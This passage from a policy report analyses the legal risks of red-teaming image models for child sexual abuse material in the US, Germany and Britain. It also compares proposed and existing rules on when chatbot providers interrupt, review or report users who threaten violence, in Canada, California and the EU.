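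The federal possession offence has one narrow defence, for a person who has fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and lets nobody else see them. It suits someone who finds an image by accident much better than someone who tests a model. If a model produced CSAM once in every 1,000 attempts, a test of 10,000 attempts would leave the tester with about ten images. A tester who stopped after two images would know that the model could fail, but not how often, and could not safely test it again after a repair. A tester who showed an image to a colleague would also lose the defence, which does not apply to charges of producing or distributing the material.

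A developer that does not test lacks the knowledge that the possession offence requires. One that tests and finds CSAM may have to report its own staff, because providers must report any apparent violation they know about.

In October 2024 Ross Goldman, a Justice Department lawyer, told a panel that there were "no gaps" in federal law on CSAM, including AI-generated material, according to Communications Daily's *DOJ Official* (2024). That coverage helps prosecutors, but it also makes no exception for testers. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that companies and researchers had no federal protection when testing AI models for such material. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possessing CSAM, but that exemption does not protect testers from federal prosecution.

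Not testing may be riskier in Germany. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) concludes that developers, researchers and company representatives may be criminally liable under German law for CSAM that users generate. A German developer could therefore face charges whether or not it tested its model. The risk depends partly on the model's intended purpose and the provider's moderation policies.

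### Tests that developers forgo

Prosecutors have little reason to charge an honest tester, but even a small risk of prosecution can be enough to prevent testing. Suppose that testing would save a developer $6 million in expected lawsuits and bad publicity, and that a prosecution would cost it $2 billion. The developer would test only if its lawyers put the chance of prosecution below 0.3% ($6 million / $2 billion), by the same R / F rule as for scanning in Europe. The employees who do the testing also risk prison and registration as sex offenders, and their employer can't take on that risk for them.

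Thorn is a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. David Rust-Smith, one of its senior engineers, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming and research on particular models if it could, "but we don't", because it is so unclear which parts are legally risky. When one of Thorn's own models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to store and review CSAM, whereas an ordinary software team could look at the failures and try a fix the same day.

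Companies have nevertheless promised to do this testing. In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide from Tech Coalition, recommends realistic tests "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". For image models these aims conflict, because the most realistic tests are the most likely to break the law. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how. They may test only text, which carries much less risk than making images.

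Developers can also test for the danger indirectly. Thorn suggests that a model that can depict children and can separately depict adult nudity is capable of combining them, so two lawful tests may reveal the danger without anybody creating an illegal picture. Such tests are less useful for showing that a model is safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary experiments in which her team removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still combine that concept with others, for example to produce a child wearing glasses. A developer that had filtered its data this thoroughly might reasonably assume that its model was safe, and could not discover the mistake without a direct test.

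### Remedies in the United States

Pfefferkorn would prefer a short, tightly drawn federal statute that protects good-faith testers from prosecution. She and Mithani also discuss several alternatives.

| Remedy | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | A new president cannot revoke it | Congress has to pass it |
| Public letter from the Justice Department | Quick, and the department adopted a similar policy for security researchers in 2022 | The department can withdraw it at any time |
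| Executive order | Quick | A president can revoke it at any time |
| Private agreement with the Justice Department | Can fit one company's tests | Every company needs its own |
| State exemption | Legislatures can act without waiting for Congress | Federal prosecutors can ignore it |

The 2022 policy directed prosecutors not to use the main federal hacking law against "good-faith security research". A similar letter on image models would probably reassure large companies but would not bind state prosecutors. Executive orders in this field have also proved easy to undo. A report that President Biden commissioned called for more research into red teaming for CSAM and noted the legal barriers, but President Trump revoked Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office.

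Bills in Congress have dealt with related problems. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in July 2025, would protect developers that screen their training data. When announcing the bill, Cornyn said many companies do not screen for harmful material because the datasets are so large and the computing cost is so high. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in data collected by automated tools. Nobody could sue a developer for screening that followed the framework, unless the developer acted with malice, gross negligence or similar fault, or broke the federal law against producing CSAM.

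The bill would give companies like Amazon a reason to keep scanning public web data, and because it doesn't protect gross negligence, it might also encourage them to check what they find before reporting it. It would not protect a company that tests a finished model. Even for screening, it only rules out a "cause of action", which normally means a civil claim, whereas the existing immunity for reporting CSAM also covers criminal charges. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegiList's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025).

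That month US Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), which would require chatbot providers to assess risks to children and forbid them to "knowingly or recklessly" offer a chatbot that depicts CSAM. A jury might well call a provider reckless if it released an image generator without checking whether it could produce such material. If Congress passed such a rule without also protecting testers, a careful developer would have to either break one law by testing or risk breaking another by not testing.

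Pfefferkorn says some people in Congress resist a safe harbor because they feel that making red teaming safer merely helps large technology companies, which "ought to be punished, not helped". They are confusing testing a model with releasing it. Congress could protect a company that creates an illegal image during a test and still hold it liable if it finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway. The test results would be powerful evidence in a lawsuit over the release, so some companies would still prefer not to know about flaws, but they could no longer use the criminal law as an excuse for not testing.

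### Britain's authorised testers

The British government decided it had to change the law. Its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, dated 12 November 2025, states that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether an AI model can produce CSAM. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

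Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to create defences for people the government has authorised to test technology. These testers may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a tool to produce illegal material, or whether the tool "may be used" to produce it. The second purpose makes the scheme useful to ordinary developers, whose models are meant for lawful work. An earlier version of the bill covered only investigations of purpose-built generators. The Act also extends beyond CSAM to extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults, so an authorised tester could check for most of the kinds of images Grok produced.

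The Act does not specify who qualifies. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as IWF as possible testers, and the memorandum adds officials in government departments. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine at most.

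Nobody can use the defence until ministers make regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and section 111, which gives ministers the power to make the regulations, took effect on 29 June. Until ministers use that power, a British developer that tests its model for CSAM still risks prosecution.

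The regulations will have to specify what happens when an authorised tester makes a mistake. If a company loses its whole defence because an employee stored a file on the wrong server, its staff could face prosecution for the original, far more serious offence. Cautious companies might then not apply for authorisation. A fine for the breach alone would punish carelessness without making honest testers fear prison. American developers also face the problem that British authorisation is no defence in an American court. They could run the tests in Britain, but their engineers in California could not receive the images without legal risk.

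The same Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a tool "made or adapted for use for creating" CSAM. The offence had not taken effect by August 2026. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. The offence's wording supports this claim for general-purpose models. But people who possess or supply such a tool have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was, so a website that hosts other people's models may be legally safer if it does not examine them. The Act reduces this incentive by also protecting a host that promptly removes the tool once it knows about it.

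### Who should do the testing

An offender might pose as a safety researcher to exploit a safe harbor, so Pfefferkorn would protect only a company's employees and contractors. Britain's scheme screens people in advance, which should be safer but slower. Her version would probably produce more testing, because a company could start without permission, while a ministry could take months to consider an application and might reject a small, unfamiliar charity.

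Either scheme lets a company decide whether to test. Like Europe's permission to scan messages, both schemes help developers that already want to act but give the others no reason to start. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted Britain to go further for this reason, and that one called for Britain to require developers to use the new defence.

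In the United States, a duty to test AI models would be easier to impose than a duty to scan users' files. A developer that tests its own model doesn't search anyone's private files, so the Fourth Amendment should hardly be an obstacle.

Even compulsory tests would miss much of the material, because offenders often use open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Many of the images come from models whose training data included real abuse images. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before. Testing Grok or ChatGPT would not affect models that offenders already have on their own computers. Testing the next open model before release could help if its developer was willing to withhold it.

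A developer that tests its own product also has an interest in a reassuring result. It can hire outsiders for sessions like those advertised in Thorn's *Red Teaming for AI Companies*, but it can usually keep findings it dislikes private. Independent researchers don't have a client to please, but they would have no legal protection under Pfefferkorn's condition.

Independent researchers face obstacles even when the tests involve nothing illegal. Terms of service written to deter misuse can also forbid researchers from probing a model for dangerous behaviour. In March 2024 a group of AI researchers warned that some of their colleagues feared losing their accounts or being sued for such work. They proposed that major developers promise not to retaliate against good-faith safety research. They considered companies' existing researcher programmes a poor substitute because these were underfunded,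 represented too few communities and were not independent of the companies' interests.

That promise would help a researcher who studies whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It would not be enough for one who tests for CSAM, because a company can waive its own right to sue but cannot stop the state from prosecuting. Under Britain's scheme, an authorised charity that tested Grok would have a defence to a criminal charge, but xAI could still close the charity's account for breaking the terms of service.

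## New laws and proposals for AI providers

Protecting testers helps developers learn what a model can do, but it doesn't settle how they should respond to a user who seems dangerous. A bill before Canada's Parliament would make chatbot companies publish how they decide whether to call the police. A California bill would have made them pause a troubling conversation until an employee read it. The European Union already requires some online services to report threats to life. Some commentators want a tipline where experts would screen reports before police see them.

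| Design | Trigger | What the company must do | Immunity for mistaken reports | Maximum penalty | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Bill C-34 | A user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone | Interrupt the chat and offer human crisis help; publish any criteria for telling the police | None | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater; more for defying an order | A new Digital Safety Commission |
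| California's AB 1988 | A user expresses intent or desire to harm themselves or others | Warn the user, then pause the chat until a person reviews it | None | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Private lawsuits and a yearly report to the state |
| Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act | The company becomes aware of a suspected crime that threatens life or safety | Promptly tell the authorities | None in the Article | 6% of worldwide turnover | National regulators and the European Commission |
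| Expert tipline | Not settled | Report to experts, who decide whether to tell the police | Not settled | Not settled | The expert body |

### Canada's disclosure bill

Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to break off as soon as a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human.

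Section 58 covers reports to the police. Each company would file a "digital safety plan" with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish a version of it. The plan would have to describe the "criteria and processes, if any" that the company uses to decide whether to tell the police about content suggesting that someone may kill or seriously hurt another person. It would also have to state how many reports the company made, to which police forces and in what circumstances. The public version would have to omit the circumstances and could omit trade secrets and confidential technical information.

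The words "if any" would let a company without criteria comply by saying that it has none. A company that left its criteria out of the plan could face a penalty of up to 3% of its global revenue. But a company that described its criteria truthfully, and then did not report a user it believed was about to kill someone, would face no penalty under section 58.

Publishing the plans would still let outsiders compare companies, which they can't do while only OpenAI discloses a count. But the plans would give only the number of reports that companies make, so OpenAI's June 2025 decision not to report Van Rootselaar would not have appeared in one. To reveal such decisions, the bill would also have to require companies to publish how many cases their reviewers considered and dismissed. Attackers can also learn from published criteria what not to write, and a company that expects plaintiffs to quote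 its criteria in court has a reason to keep them vague.

Section 17 may turn out to matter more. It requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, what information they should provide and how. A court deciding whether a company had been careless could well consult the guidelines, even though they would not be binding, so ignoring them would raise the company's expected liability for not reporting. The section describes the danger loosely, as "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious harm. Guidelines that repeated this phrase would cover far more users than OpenAI's test of an "imminent and credible" risk. The Commission would first have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, who may well give it opposing advice.

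The bill would not give companies immunity for mistaken reports to the police. The closest provision is section 114, which would keep some of what companies tell the Commission in confidence out of court. This can include users' conversations if the company had agreed with the user to keep them confidential. The section may make companies more candid with the regulator, but it would not protect them from users they wrongly report.

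Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires companies to search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot can hardly interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill, as section 51 requires, unless software checks for such messages. The two sections are compatible if the software responds within the conversation and alerts nobody. A company could therefore satisfy section 51 with an automatic message and never acquire actual knowledge of the threat.

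The bill postpones the decision on whether companies must notify the police. The minister must begin a review within three years of the review clause taking effect, and the resulting report must recommend whether to impose this duty. Until then, section 52 lets the Commission prescribe further measures for users who express an intention to kill. Its wording may be broad enough to cover notifying the police, but the review clause suggests that Parliament intends to make that decision itself.

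On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the debate has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech, not reports to the police. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) quotes an opposition MP who said the government estimates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin issuing rules and guidance. The review comes after that, so Canada probably won't have a recommendation on compulsory reporting before 2030.

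### California's warning and pause

California's *SB 243*, passed in 2025, bars companion chatbot platforms from operating without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, but it does not have to cover users who threaten other people.

AB 1988, by Assembly Member Gail Pellerin, would have filled that gap. As introduced in February 2026, the bill would have required a chatbot that detected an expression of intent to harm oneself or others to urge the user to seek human support. If the user repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot would have had to stop responding for 20 minutes, after which the conversation could have resumed where it left off. No employee would have had to read anything.

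The 14 April version replaced the timer with human review. After a first "credible crisis expression", the company would have to warn the user and display the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to suspend the chatbot's replies until an employee or agent had read the messages in context, chosen a response and recorded the reasons. The company would also have to monitor conversations for such expressions, considering context, not just keywords.

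Depending on the company's own policy, the reviewer could end the pause, close the account or notify "any appropriate contacts or authorities", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an official analysis of the bill. The bill therefore required a company to conduct a review but not to report what it found, whereas American law on child sexual abuse material requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it.

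AB 1988's duty to review conversations would have made it much harder for companies to stay ignorant by not reading them. Under the earlier proposals for a court-made duty, a company could escape liability by employing fewer reviewers. Under AB 1988, it would have broken the law by leaving a paused conversation unread, and every hour of delay would have annoyed a customer who might be paying. Companies would still have influenced how many conversations reached a reviewer, because software has to identify which statements are credible.

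Compulsory monitoring could also have raised the same Fourth Amendment objection as compulsory scanning for child sexual abuse material. California could reply that the monitoring was meant to help people in crisis and that the bill let the company decide whether to report anyone to the police. A judge might accept that, but defendants could still raise the objection in every prosecution that began with a pause.

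A pause is worthwhile on much weaker evidence than a police report is. Suppose a pause costs $20 in staff time and annoyance and has a 5% chance of preventing an attack that would do $2 million of harm. When the threat is real, the pause prevents $100,000 of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real threat exceeds 1 in 5,000. The police report in the earlier illustration needed a chance of about 1 in 100. Nobody has measured how often a pause would prevent an attack, but even if the figure were 0.5% rather than 5%, a pause would be worthwhile when the chance of a real threat exceeded 1 in 500.

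Pauses may work less well against attacks planned over a long time. According to the bill's findings, violent intent often involves acute distress and rumination, which an interruption can relieve. But some attackers plan for months. The committee's analysis lists a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 after six months of planning, partly with ChatGPT. A pause is unlikely to have calmed him, although the reviewer might have noticed the plan.

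Such a user would also have learned from the warning that he could avoid a reviewer by waiting 72 hours or expressing himself differently. The woman in Florida who threatened a sheriff's office sent her two messages about twenty hours apart, so she would have triggered the pause. Someone who wrote on Monday and again on Friday would have received two warnings instead.

Every version of AB 1988 up to July 2026 covered harm to others. The bill passed its first two Assembly committees by 14 votes to 0 and 16 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026), and reached the Senate on 21 May. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) lists three Senate hearings in June, all cancelled at Pellerin's request. The bill had not moved by 3 July and appears to have died in the Senate, because the two-year session ended that summer and unfinished bills do not carry over to the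 next.

Her reasons are not public. The only opponent listed in the committee's analysis, a broadband and video association, complained that the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad. The committee had suggested merging the bill with existing law. Another California bill, which the state Senate calls Adam's Law, builds on SB 243 by requiring notice to a parent when there is a credible threat that a child will imminently self-harm. None of these three measures would require a company to call the police about a threat to someone else, or protect a company that did.

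### Europe's duty to notify

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further than either bill. A hosting service that becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. This duty applies whether the crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. If the company can't tell which country is concerned, it must notify the authorities where it is based, or Europol.

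It is uncertain whether this covers chatbots. The EU adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act does not mention chatbots. It defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. A service that saves conversations so that users can return to them seems to fit this definition. A company could argue that it stores messages only as part of generating answers, and this argument is stronger when the user has asked it not to save the chat. The dispute over who writes a chatbot's replies, which is very important under Section 230, matters little here because the user writes the threat.

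The duty in Article 18 applies only to what a company is aware of, and the Act elsewhere rules out any general obligation to monitor users. Companies therefore have the same reason not to look as they do under the American duty to report child sexual abuse material. A company that does look has a strong reason to report, since the maximum fine for breaking the Act is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Article gives no immunity for mistaken reports. Reports that the Article requires should have a lawful basis under EU data protection law, but a company that reports on weaker grounds cannot count on that.

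The Act does not require hosts to publish how many notifications they make under Article 18, so it is hard to know how often companies comply with that duty. Canada's bill would require a count of such reports but would not require companies to make them. If Canada's ministers want evidence on whether a duty leads to too many reports, European figures would be the obvious source, and a requirement to publish them would cost very little.

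### An expert tipline

Some commentators would have AI companies report to an independent body instead of the police. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab describes a "digital safety commission" whose trained threat assessors would sort the reports. He compares it to FINTRAC, the Canadian agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions and decides which to pass on. C-34 would create a body with almost the same name, but its guidelines would have companies report directly to the RCMP.

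Screening could remove most of the false reports that get past a company's own review. In the earlier example, a company's reviewers passed on 576 real attackers and about 4,000 harmless users. If experts then passed on 90% of the attackers and 10% of the harmless users, the police would receive about 518 correct reports and 400 false ones. More than half of the reports would be correct, instead of one in eight, but the experts would also wrongly screen out about 58 attackers.

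At four hours a case, those 4,576 cases would take about 18,300 hours, or a year's work for ten people. If companies skipped their own review and forwarded every alert, the experts would receive about 80,700 cases and need 170 people to handle them. A tipline would therefore work much better if the law required someone at the company to read each conversation first.

A tipline also changes when companies should report. Police visits were a large part of the $20,000 that a false report cost society in the earlier illustration. Suppose the average cost fell to $2,000, including the experts' time, because most cases ended without a visit. With the other figures unchanged, the right threshold would be (2,000 + 500) / (2,000,000 + 2,000), or about 0.12%, compared with 1.0% for reports that go directly to the police. A company that reported at 0.25% would therefore report too often to the police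 but not often enough to experts.

Diab doubts that a tipline would solve the underlying problem, because companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations and the experts would still be judging from fragments of text. His privacy objection applies no matter who receives the reports, but his objection about fragments applies only if the experts see nothing beyond the company's report. If the law let them check police records, they could learn whether a user had access to guns or had recently threatened a neighbour. This would improve their judgements, but it would also let a public body search the police records of people who had only written something alarming.

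In the United States, the tipline might also require a change in the law. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception would not cover reports to a tipline run by a charity, or most of the doubtful cases that experts would be best placed to assess. Congress would also have to decide who is liable when the experts dismiss a report and the user then kills someone. If the company remained liable, it would have reason to call the police anyway.

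### The argument over compulsory reports

Diab's main argument against compulsory reporting of threats is that companies know too little about their users. In Canada, doctors must already report suspected child abuse, banks must report suspicious transactions, and internet providers must report child sexual abuse material. A threat is different, he argues, because the company has to predict what someone will do. Professional threat assessors look at a person's intent, capability and history, including mental illness, criminal record and access to weapons. A chatbot company has little beyond the conversation, and people often use violent language to write crime novels, play games or complain about their boss.

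He uses Tumbler Ridge as his example. OpenAI knew only what Van Rootselaar had typed. She had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once, and the police had made several mental-health calls to her home. They had also seized guns from the household, and the lawful owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, then petitioned to get them back.

These facts can support the opposite conclusion. The police knew about the guns and the hospital stays but not the conversations about gun violence, while OpenAI knew only about the conversations. Neither could assess the danger properly, and only a report would have combined what they knew. A company that doesn't know a user's circumstances has equally good reason not to decide alone that the user is dangerous or that the user is harmless.

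Diab also warns that a duty to report would lead companies to report ambiguous messages to protect themselves, leaving already busy police to sort them. The experience of banks and child abuse hotlines supports him, at least for duties that apply on mere suspicion and carry heavy penalties. His objection is weaker against a duty that applies only once a company's reviewers conclude that a user probably means to hurt someone. Such a duty would produce few reports, but it would also give reviewers a reason not to record that conclusion.

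His third concern, which also applies to voluntary reporting, is that people who expect a police report will stop discussing difficult feelings with chatbots. OpenAI already reports some users, so a law that required roughly the same reports might frighten few additional people, but one that required a hundred times as many could frighten many more.

Supporters of a duty think it is too risky to leave the choice to companies that profit from the conversations. As Marple pointed out, a report can embarrass the company. The company also writes the policy, applies it and decides what to disclose, so the public may learn of a bad decision only after people have died. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that public relations staff overruled OpenAI's investigators, which OpenAI denies. If this happened, no rule in force in 2025 would have prevented it.

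Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each provider, as Canada did with OpenAI after the shooting. Police and mental-health professionals would help. Such agreements are quick and easy to revise. But OpenAI made its promises under national attention, while ministers were threatening to legislate, and a company that is still unknown will face no such pressure. A voluntary agreement also gives the government little recourse if the company quietly raises its threshold later.

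Both sides want outside experts to shape the decision, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026) quotes Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, who thinks C-34's effectiveness will depend on how its details are worked out. The most important detail is probably the guidelines on notifying the RCMP. Precise guidelines could give companies much of the guidance Diab wants without the penalties he fears.

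### One conversation under each design

Suppose a young man asks a chatbot on Monday how long police took to reach several school shootings, and adds that the people at his old school "deserve it". On Wednesday he writes that he would love to "make them all feel it". When the chatbot asks whether he is all right, he says he is writing a screenplay. He mentions no weapon or date. A well-informed reviewer would put the chance that he is planning an attack at 0.5%.

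Under C-34, the company would first have to decide whether he had expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone. He has expressed a wish, so the company could reasonably conclude that he had not expressed an intention, and let the conversation continue. If it interrupted him, it would offer him a crisis worker, whom he could ignore. Nobody would have to read the messages or call the police, and if nobody called, the public would never know about the case.

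AB 1988 covered a "desire" to harm others, so Wednesday's message would probably have counted. If Monday's message also counted, the chatbot would have stopped replying until an employee had read both days' messages. The employee would most likely have accepted the screenplay explanation, written a sentence saying why, and restored the account. That sentence would have become important evidence if the user later attacked the school. If the software had missed Monday's message, the user would have received only a warning.

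In Europe, if Article 18 covers the chatbot, the outcome would depend on whether anyone at the company had read the conversation. If nobody had, the company could say it was unaware of any threat. Once an employee had read it, the company would have to decide whether it suspected that a crime was likely. A 0.5% chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, but a company worried about a fine might report him anyway. By the earlier figures, that would be a mistake, because a report to the police is worthwhile only when the chance is above about 1.0%.

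If there were a tipline, the company should report him to it, because 0.5% is well above the 0.12% at which an expert's attention becomes worthwhile. The expert could call him, ask about the screenplay and, if the law allowed it, check whether he had access to a gun. If he had forty pages of script and no weapon, the case could end without a police visit. If the police had recently returned seized guns to someone in his household, the same two messages would be much more worrying.
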